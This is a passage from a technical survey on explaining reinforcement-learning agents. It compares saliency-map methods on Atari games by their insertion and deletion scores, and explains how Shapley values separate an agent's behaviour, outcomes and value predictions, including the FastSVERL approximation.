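They ran the insertion test with two fillers, black and random noise. They measured two outputs because a Q-value mixes state-value and advantage. To test how well a map captures the state-value, they divided the chosen action's Q-value by its value in the full frame. To estimate the advantage, they subtracted the average Q-value over all actions from the chosen action's Q-value. Maps with random scores provided a baseline.

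The researchers first tried 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of varied frames. For each method, they chose the best settings that took at most three seconds per map. This limit ruled out single-pixel occlusion, which did better than the 2 by 2 patches they used.

The table below gives the average areas with black filler. The LIME column gives the best of three versions, which differ in how they divide the frame into superpixels.

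| Output and game | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Q-value, Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Q-value, Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Advantage, Ms. Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
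| Advantage, Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Advantage, Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Advantage, Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that occlusion is best for the state value and SARFA for the advantage. SARFA had the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout, but occlusion had the highest Q-value score only in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. LIME beat occlusion in the other two games.

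Differences between the maps fit this conclusion. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that the researchers inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while all the other methods often did. The score can help a network estimate how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

Some of the areas are surprisingly large. The Q-value curve ends at 1 because the program divides by the full frame's Q-value. If the area is the curve's average height, as seems likely from the numbers, an area of 3.08 means that the partly restored frames had Q-values averaging about three times that of the full frame.

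The test therefore measures how much the top-ranked pixels raise the output, which isn't quite the same as how much the network uses them. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map gets a large area by ranking pellets first and dangerous ghosts last, even if the ghosts affect the Q-value more. Blur scores have no sign, so they rank both highly, which may explain some of the method's poor results. Measuring how close the output is to its final value at each step would avoid the problem.

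### Why the filler changes the winner

When the filler was random noise, the methods often did no better than random maps. For the advantage, random maps had the largest area in two games, scoring 0.40 in Frostbite, where the best method scored 0.38, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, where the best method scored 0.87. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between frames, so the test failed to distinguish the methods from random maps.

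Huber and colleagues then changed how two of the methods alter the frame. They used grey instead of black patches for occlusion, and blurred instead of black spots for SARFA. In Ms. Pac-Man, the results were:

| Map | Q-value, black filler | Q-value, noise filler | Advantage, black filler | Advantage, noise filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
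| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the filler was black, changing the occlusion colour from black to grey lowered the occlusion method's score from almost six times the random baseline to below it. When the filler was noise, the same change had roughly the opposite effect.

A linear network shows why this happens. Suppose pixel $i$ has value $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the filler has value $f_i$. Occluding the pixel lowers the output by

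$$w_i\,(s_i - f_i)$$

Restoring the same pixel in the insertion test raises the output by exactly this amount. If occlusion and the test use the same filler, sorting the pixels by their occlusion scores is then guaranteed to give the largest possible area.

Changing the filler can change how occlusion ranks pixels. Suppose a pellet pixel has value 1 and weight 1, and a background pixel has value 0 and weight −2. Black occlusion scores them 1 and 0, ranking the pellet first. Grey occlusion, with a filler value of 0.5, scores them 0.5 and 1, ranking the background first. Random noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, which is probably why grey occlusion did well with noise. Black occlusion always gives a black background pixel a score of 0, even though removing noise there may help the network most.

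Real networks aren't linear, but the Ms. Pac-Man results follow the same pattern. An insertion test therefore partly ranks methods by how closely their perturbations resemble the test's filler. The comparison between occlusion and SARFA with black filler is reasonably fair because both methods used black. The blur method was at a disadvantage in that comparison, though it also did poorly with noise.

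Huber and colleagues recommend choosing a perturbation that suits the question. They think the dependence on the perturbation may be a flaw in current methods, whereas the difference between state-value and advantage comes from the agent itself.

Researchers still differ in what they put in place of missing pixels. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for models that handle both images and text, adds pixels to a blank canvas. *FRInGe* (2026) starts from a blurred copy of the image, where each pixel is an average over a window about a tenth as wide as the image. On an 84 by 84 pixel Atari frame, that window would be nine pixels wide, so a small ball would already be visible as a faint smear before the test restored any pixels.

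Comparing scores between networks is also difficult. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) rescales each model's average curve by its lowest and highest points, because different classifiers can express the same confidence with different probabilities. Huber and colleagues rescaled each frame's curve to run from 0 to 1, but this made the scores vary more than any other option. Their agents sometimes gave the fully covered frame a higher value than the real one, which inverted the curve.

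### Why SARFA wins this test but not at reconstructing actions

Chen and colleagues found that OC-1 reconstructed the grid Pac-Man agent's moves more often than SARFA did, which seems to conflict with SARFA's lead on the advantage. But the two studies used different versions of occlusion. In the final benchmark, Huber and colleagues applied occlusion to raw Q-values, so its scores included changes in state-value, which SARFA's softmax removes.

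Chen and colleagues applied occlusion after the softmax, which removed the difference between SARFA and occlusion that probably helped SARFA most in the benchmark. The two methods then differed only in SARFA's second term.

The tests also use the scores differently. An insertion test depends on how a method ranks pixels for one known action, while action reconstruction depends on the label the method gives each object. A method can therefore rank pixels well for the chosen action and still mislabel an object when it compares several actions.

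Huber and colleagues tried occlusion after a softmax while choosing their settings, but the version they selected didn't include the softmax. Their results therefore don't show whether SARFA's second term contributed to its success. Running both methods after the softmax with the same black patches would show whether it did.

### Gradients, relevance propagation and perturbations on the same agent

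The benchmark contains no gradient-based methods. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), a master's thesis from Hamburg, compared eight methods from different families on two DQN agents that play Breakout. The weaker agent averaged 38 points and the stronger one 380.

This was a deletion test run during play. At every step, the program computed a map for the real frame, erased a set percentage of the highest-scoring pixels, and let the agent choose its move from the damaged frame, while the game itself continued normally. Helmboldt recorded how many pixels the program had to erase before the agent's score fell to 5% of its normal level, testing up to 10% of the frame.

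| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb superpixels | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift superpixels | Not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

Grad-CAM weights the patterns found by a convolutional layer according to their average gradients, which gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by a finer gradient map.

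Relevance propagation did best because it erased the ball. Erasing 0.5% of the frame, about 35 pixels, left the stronger agent with a score near zero, and the score stayed there as the program erased more. Nobody can play Breakout without seeing the ball, so a program that found the ball and knew nothing about the network would probably have done just as well. This result is therefore weak evidence that relevance propagation reveals how the network works.

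When RISE erased part of the brick wall but left the ball and paddle visible, the agent's score collapsed, although the change would hardly bother a human player. This fits Beylier and colleagues' finding that some DQN agents depend heavily on the bricks. The gradient-based methods mostly highlighted the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks. Helmboldt therefore recommends using relevance propagation and RISE together, since each finds something the other misses.

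The damaged wall may also have confused the agent simply because it looked unfamiliar. The thesis has no baseline that erases the same number of randomly chosen brick pixels, which would have helped rule this out. The agents also played only one game for each method and percentage, and some curves fluctuated strongly. The weaker agent's 0.3% for relevance propagation came from a brief dip, and its score then rose to as much as 35% of normal.

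SmoothGrad failed partly because the test replaced erased pixels with black. Its maps often highlighted empty background that was already black, so erasing it changed nothing, and the test couldn't show whether the agent used those areas.

### Judging maps by eye

Other comparisons rely on how the maps look. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) studied six gradient-based methods on Breakout and Seaquest. They found plain gradients too noisy and preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

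Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their sanity check that guided backpropagation works much like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game-playing agents because the maps differed between well-trained and badly trained agents, though they don't report randomising any layers. The maps also helped them find programming mistakes. One Seaquest agent scored over 3,000 points although the part of its network that estimates the state-value was faulty. The maps for that part were strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to discover two errors.

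This is good evidence that the maps contain some information about the network, but not that they single out what the agent uses, because a method that outlines every object would also look convincing. Rosynski and colleagues found no sign that Grad-CAM highlighted the particular fish an agent was chasing or avoiding.

The same caution applies to relevance propagation. Huber and colleagues report that later researchers extended the sanity check to these methods and found that some depended little on the network's weights. The maps of Beylier and colleagues clearly depended on training, since the share of relevance on the same bricks varied greatly between agents. But those agents differed in all their layers, so comparing them can't show how much the output layer matters.

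Xing, Nagata and colleagues compared gradient-based maps with blur and SARFA maps in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022). They used a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a green object and avoid a yellow and a blue one. The blur and SARFA maps highlighted only the agent and the green object, while the gradient-based maps also highlighted other parts of the grid. The researchers considered the blur and SARFA maps easier to interpret. But an agent that has to avoid the yellow and blue objects may well use their positions, so a cleaner map could be less accurate.

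They then trained a new agent to copy the original agent's actions while keeping its own gradients small wherever the original agent's blur map was dark. Plain gradients of the new agent quickly produced clean maps. These maps may describe the new agent well, because training made it less sensitive to the other pixels, but they don't show that the blur maps accurately described the original agent.

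None of these three studies compared the fidelity of occlusion or SARFA with that of a gradient-based method. Chen and colleagues' agreement scores cover both perturbation and gradient-based methods, but they also depend on the voting rule and the choice of distance.

### A system whose workings are known

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, which is fully understood, unlike a trained network. They wrote two versions of the console that can calculate derivatives, and both exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a standard emulator in 64 games. A researcher can ask which byte of memory or game code determines a pixel, then check the answer against how the console is known to work.

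The console makes many yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful derivatives, so Maier and colleagues calculate derivatives from smooth approximations. A wrong attribution could therefore come from the approximation instead of the explanation method. They have so far demonstrated the idea on the path from the joystick to the screen, but have not ranked any methods. A console is also very different from a trained network, so a method that finds the right byte of the console's memory could still be wrong about why an agent turned left.

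## How do Shapley values separate behaviour from performance?

Occlusion hides one feature while all the others stay visible, so it misses features that can substitute for each other and counts joint effects more than once. Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging a feature's effect over the sets of features that could already be visible. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff fairly among people who cooperate. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Bath have used them to separate what an agent does from how much reward it earns.

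### Dividing the credit

Suppose an agent that observes neither of two features, A and B, goes left with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.7 if it observes only A, 0.5 if it observes only B, and 1.0 if it observes both. If we reveal A first, A adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.3. If we reveal B first, B adds nothing and A then adds 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders, which is 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B. The two values sum to 0.5, the total change in the probability.

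Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.3. The scores sum to 0.8 because both include the 0.3 of the change that requires both features.

For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and the characteristic function $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$.

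*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Occlusion would give all three a score of 0, because the other two still have a majority when any one party is removed.

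Shapley proved that only these values meet all four of the following conditions. The values sum to the total change, features with identical effects get equal values, and a feature that never makes a difference gets 0. If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The paper wrongly states that the condition giving 0 to features without effect follows from the other three. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three but still gives a share to features that have no effect.

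### Acting on part of the input

The formula needs an output for every set of known features, but a policy accepts only complete states. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, fill this gap by averaging over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ then becomes

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

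where $s_C$ stands for the known feature values and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in $s'$ when it is in a state with those values. This avoids impossible frames, and of all policies limited to the same features, the average deviates least from the original policy in mean squared error.

An example from the appendix of *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* shows the calculation. An agent moves clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, but the agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. The table describes the agent in square 3.

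| Known features | Probability of north | Probability of west |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Number | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of the number** | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| **Shapley value of the colour** | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Knowing that the square is green makes north and west more likely by the same amount. A map for the chosen action alone would show a small positive score for the colour, but not that the colour supports a wrong move equally.

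### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2023 paper distinguishes between explaining an agent's decisions, its performance and its value function. The 2025 framework calls these behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and gives each its own characteristic function.

| Explains | Output when only the features in $C$ are known |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$, the averaged probability of action $a$ |
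| Outcomes | The expected return from $s$ if the agent acts on $\tilde\pi_s(C)$ whenever it is in $s$ and on its normal policy everywhere else |
| Predictions | $\sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v(s')$, the average of the value estimate $\hat v$ over matching states |

When Shapley values are used to explain outcomes, hiding a feature changes what the agent does, and the calculation includes the consequences of that change. In another small grid from the paper, the agent gets −1 for every move and +10 for reaching a goal, and it starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. A wall blocks the way north from square 1, so from there the agent has to go east to square 2 and then north three times. One seventh of the agent's visits are to square 1, and it goes north from all the other squares.

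If the agent knows neither of its coordinates in square 1, it goes east with probability 1/7. It therefore needs seven attempts on average to get past the wall, and its expected return is 0. If it knows only $y$, it can only tell that it is in square 1 or 2, so it goes east with probability 1/3 and its expected return is 4. Knowing $x$ alone identifies square 1 and raises the expected return to 6. The Shapley value of $x$ is therefore (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and that of $y$ is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

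In square 2, $y$ has a negative Shapley value. The agent should go north there, but knowing only $y$ makes it more likely to go east, as it would in square 1. The expected return drops from 6.83 with no information to 6.5 with only $y$.

An input can also affect an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle at a junction where the left and right turns lead to the destination equally fast. The vehicle turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign gets credit for the behaviour but none for the outcome. An ordinary saliency map for "left" would highlight the sign, and a viewer could easily conclude that the vehicle needs the sign to drive well.

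### Why explaining a value estimate does not explain performance

Several earlier papers, on subjects such as traffic signals and emergency control of power grids, applied Shapley values to an agent's value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will get. Beechey and colleagues argue that these Shapley values do not show which features help the agent earn reward, because averaging value estimates never changes what the agent does.

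Their example is a two-by-two grid below a row of goals, where the best move is always north. Each move again gives −1 and reaching a goal gives +10, so the Q-value of north is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. The agent visits all four squares equally often, so with no features known the estimate is the average, 8.5. In the lower-left square, revealing $y$ lowers the estimate to 8 whether or not $x$ is known, so $y$ has a Shapley value of −0.5.

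But the agent goes north whichever inputs are hidden, and always gets 8 from this square. Hiding $y$ would not change that, so the outcome value of $y$ is 0. The −0.5 correctly explains the forecast, because the lower row is farther from the goal and $y$ reveals which row the agent is in.

Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite error. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is 0 in every position and every square gets a prediction value of 0. But when the agent has to block a line, it may lose if it can't see the opponent's two marks. The outcome values correctly identify those two squares as important.

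Prediction values can point to features that an agent should change, although the grid and tic-tac-toe show that this isn't guaranteed. Beechey and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that explanations of a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance. Their later paper includes a game in which the player can re-roll two dice to reach a total of at least 10. In every state, a die had a negative prediction value exactly when the best policy re-rolled it.

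### A number for every action, or an action for every feature

Chen and colleagues also set out to explain behaviour, but their behaviour-level attribution gives each feature a single action. The behaviour values of Beechey and colleagues give each feature a value for every action. In square 3, the square-number feature gets 0.625 for north and −0.375 for west, where Chen and colleagues' method would record only "north". The colour feature supports north and west equally, but their method could record only one of them.

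The numbers are better for explaining why the agent chose one action over another. Because Shapley values add up across outputs, we can subtract the values for west from those for north. The result is 1 for the square's number and 0 for its colour, so the colour gave the agent no reason to prefer north to west. The negative numbers can also show that a ghost discourages going east, which a label can't.

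Labels are easier to turn into a predicted move, because a program can count them as votes and check the result. Adding Shapley values to the probabilities with no features known always gives the agent's exact probabilities, because the values are calculated from those probabilities in the first place. This holds for any policy and any frame, so a perfect match is not evidence that the explanation is good.

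Neither kind of behaviour explanation shows why an agent scores well over whole games. Outcome values come closer, but they measure the effect of hiding features in only one state. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides features in every state. In the grid with the wall, this version gave 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$, averaged over the states the agent visits. The method resembles letting Pac-Man play on without seeing the ghosts and comparing the scores, except that the agent acts on an average over matching states instead of an edited picture.

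An experimenter could also combine the two approaches by labelling each feature with the action for which it has the highest Shapley value. If either of two pellets is enough to make Pac-Man go west, both would get the label "west". Occlusion would score them 0 for every action and leave the label to chance. Chen and colleagues' definition allows this combination, but they did not test Shapley values.

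### Training a network to output the values

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of known features, and each requires an average over matching states. A Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536 sets. A stacked Atari input contains 28,224 numbers, so the number of sets has about 8,500 digits. According to the 2025 framework, its Minesweeper agent, with about 175,000 states, is at the limit of what is feasible for calculating all three kinds of explanation exactly.

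In November 2025, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* presented FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. It uses two networks for behaviour.

The characteristic network estimates $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. Training replaces a random set of features with a value that never occurs in the game, and the network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the remaining features. The agent never receives this masked input. In the example with coloured squares, when the network's input contains only "green", the agent's probability of choosing north is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. The input doesn't determine which, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.5, which is the characteristic value.

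The Shapley network takes a state and an action and outputs one number $\hat\phi_i$ per feature. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2$$

over visited states, actions and sets of features, drawing very small and nearly complete sets most often. The numbers for any set should therefore sum, as nearly as possible, to the change that the set produces. Afterwards, the program adds the same amount to every feature's number so that they sum to the total change.

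With the features A and B, the only sets to fit are A alone, which changes the probability by 0.2, and B alone, which changes it by 0. The network would learn these two values. The total change is 0.5, so the program splits the remaining 0.3 equally, adding 0.15 to each value. This gives the exact Shapley values, 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B.

Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return the agent would get if some features were hidden in one state. One version of the method trains this network on data from new games, and another reuses the agent's training data. The second learned faster in the experiments.

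### How accurate are the estimates?

The main accuracy tests used Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a secret code from clues. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values for comparison. The networks for outcomes reached mean squared errors below 0.01, averaged over all states and features. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which would be large for a Shapley value of, say, 0.15, so an average error below 0.01 does not alone guarantee that small values are reliable. Errors in the characteristic network also carried over into the Shapley values.

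Errors were again low in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, where behaviour and predictions could also be checked. In a separate set of grids, the amount of training depended mainly on the number of states, while adding features made little difference.

They then trained the networks on much larger versions. The table shows the final training loss of the Shapley networks.

| Guesses allowed | Features | States (at least) | Behaviour | Predictions | Outcomes |
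|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 0.0013 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 0.0010 | 0.177 | 0.633 |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 0.0019 | 0.170 | 0.757 |

For behaviour, the characteristic network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates across all sizes, and the Shapley network needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. But a low training loss shows only that the Shapley network fits the characteristic network's estimates, which may be wrong. The researchers acknowledge this, and nobody can calculate the exact values at this size.

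The behaviour losses also look better than they are, because they are averaged over these versions' 81 possible guesses, most of which have a probability close to 0. Even a Shapley network that output 0 for every feature would have a loss of at most about 0.012. The outcome losses, which are on the scale of squared returns, rose almost fivefold from the smallest of the three versions to the largest.

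In one example position from the largest version, the estimated values were high for recent guesses that narrow down the code, and neutral for empty rows and an old guess that added nothing. A sensible player would also rely on the recent guesses, but judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible has the same weakness here as with saliency maps.

A simpler variant omits the characteristic network. For each training example, it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. On the smallest Mastermind game, it halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact characteristic values. It still depends on finding matching states in the agent's stored experience, which is hard with Atari screens.

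### Have these methods reached Atari?

None of the Bath papers tests an Atari game. Their largest domain is a version of Mastermind with 36 features, and the exact calculations are limited to much smaller domains. The FastSVERL paper also warns that stored experience covers only a sparse sample of the states in high-dimensional settings, and suggests training another model to fill the gaps.

Other researchers have applied Shapley values to Atari agents by replacing the pixels or the agent with something simpler. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) trained decision trees to imitate agents based on Rainbow, a later version of DQN. The TreeSHAP algorithm can quickly calculate exact Shapley values for a decision tree. However, these values are exact only for the tree, which may use different features from the agent it imitates.

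*ReShap*, from November 2026, includes Ms. Pac-Man agents that play from the screen. It compresses four stacked frames into 16 numbers with a convolutional network and calculates Shapley values for those. This reduces the number of sets to 65,536, but a viewer can't tell which ghost or pellet mattered from a high Shapley value for one of the 16 numbers.

The Shapley values of all the features of the paper's A2C agent were negligible because the agent took the same action throughout its recorded games. Shapley values divide a change from an agent's average behaviour among its features, and this agent never departed from its average.

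For similar reasons, the plain average of a feature's behaviour values over all visited states is always 0, as proved in the 2025 framework. *ReShap* avoids this by averaging their absolute values. This ranks the features overall but doesn't show which ones encourage an action and which discourage it.

### Dependence on the visited states

An agent's Shapley values can change even if its policy does not. In the grid with the wall, suppose games start in square 1 nine times out of ten instead of half the time. The agent is then in square 1 more often, so it is more likely to go east when its position is hidden from it. As a result, the outcome values in square 1 fall from 4 to about 2.2 for $x$ and from 2 to about 1.1 for $y$.

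An explanation has to compare the agent's action with something, and the agent's usual behaviour is arguably a more meaningful reference than a black screen. Using it is reasonable as long as researchers report how they collected the states. But two agents that behave differently then have different reference points, so their Shapley values are harder to compare than their responses to the same altered frame.

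Averaging over visited states causes a more serious problem when features are correlated, because it can give credit to a feature the agent ignores. In another example from the 2025 framework, a vehicle passes two junctions. One sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the other points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Either feature identifies the junction, so each gets a behaviour value of 0.25 for the turn the vehicle makes. If we instead combine arrows and distances as though they were independent, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

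The Pong agents that relied on their opponent's paddle would pose the same difficulty. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that averaging over visited states would split the credit between them almost equally, even for an agent that ignored the ball. Varying the two heights independently would give the ball zero credit for such an agent, but it would require evaluating the agent on scenes that rarely occur in normal play.

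The researchers reply that their preferred average measures the information a feature carries, and that users need to know which assumption they are making. They also mention a causal variant that credits the feature that determines the other. In Pong, the ball's height determines the opponent's paddle's height, so this variant would credit the ball, which the agent ignores. Freezing the opponent, as Blüml and colleagues did, better shows which object the agent relies on.

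### Dependence on the list of features

The values also depend on how we divide the input. Suppose the input contains two identical copies of feature B. The agent has no new information, but the value of A rises from 0.35 to 0.40, while the two copies of B get 0.05 each. A comes after at least one copy of B in more of the possible orders, so it more often gets the credit for their joint effect. An Atari input contains many near-copies, because each object covers several pixels and appears in four stacked frames.

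Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features for tasks with images. If a program treated each object as one feature across all four frames, there would be only 4,096 possible sets of a dozen objects, few enough to evaluate one by one. The values would also be easier to read, though someone would still have to define the objects.

People can misread Shapley values even when there are few features and the values are exact. In the 2023 paper, the researchers accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, then gave a plausible explanation of why $y$ mattered more. They corrected this in 2025 and noted that their explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

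Their Minesweeper example shows a better procedure. Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome values, and the researchers suspected that seeing such a square made the agent more likely to open it. To check, they calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square, which was positive. They have not yet tested whether the values help other people understand or predict an agent, and both of their 2025 papers call for user studies.
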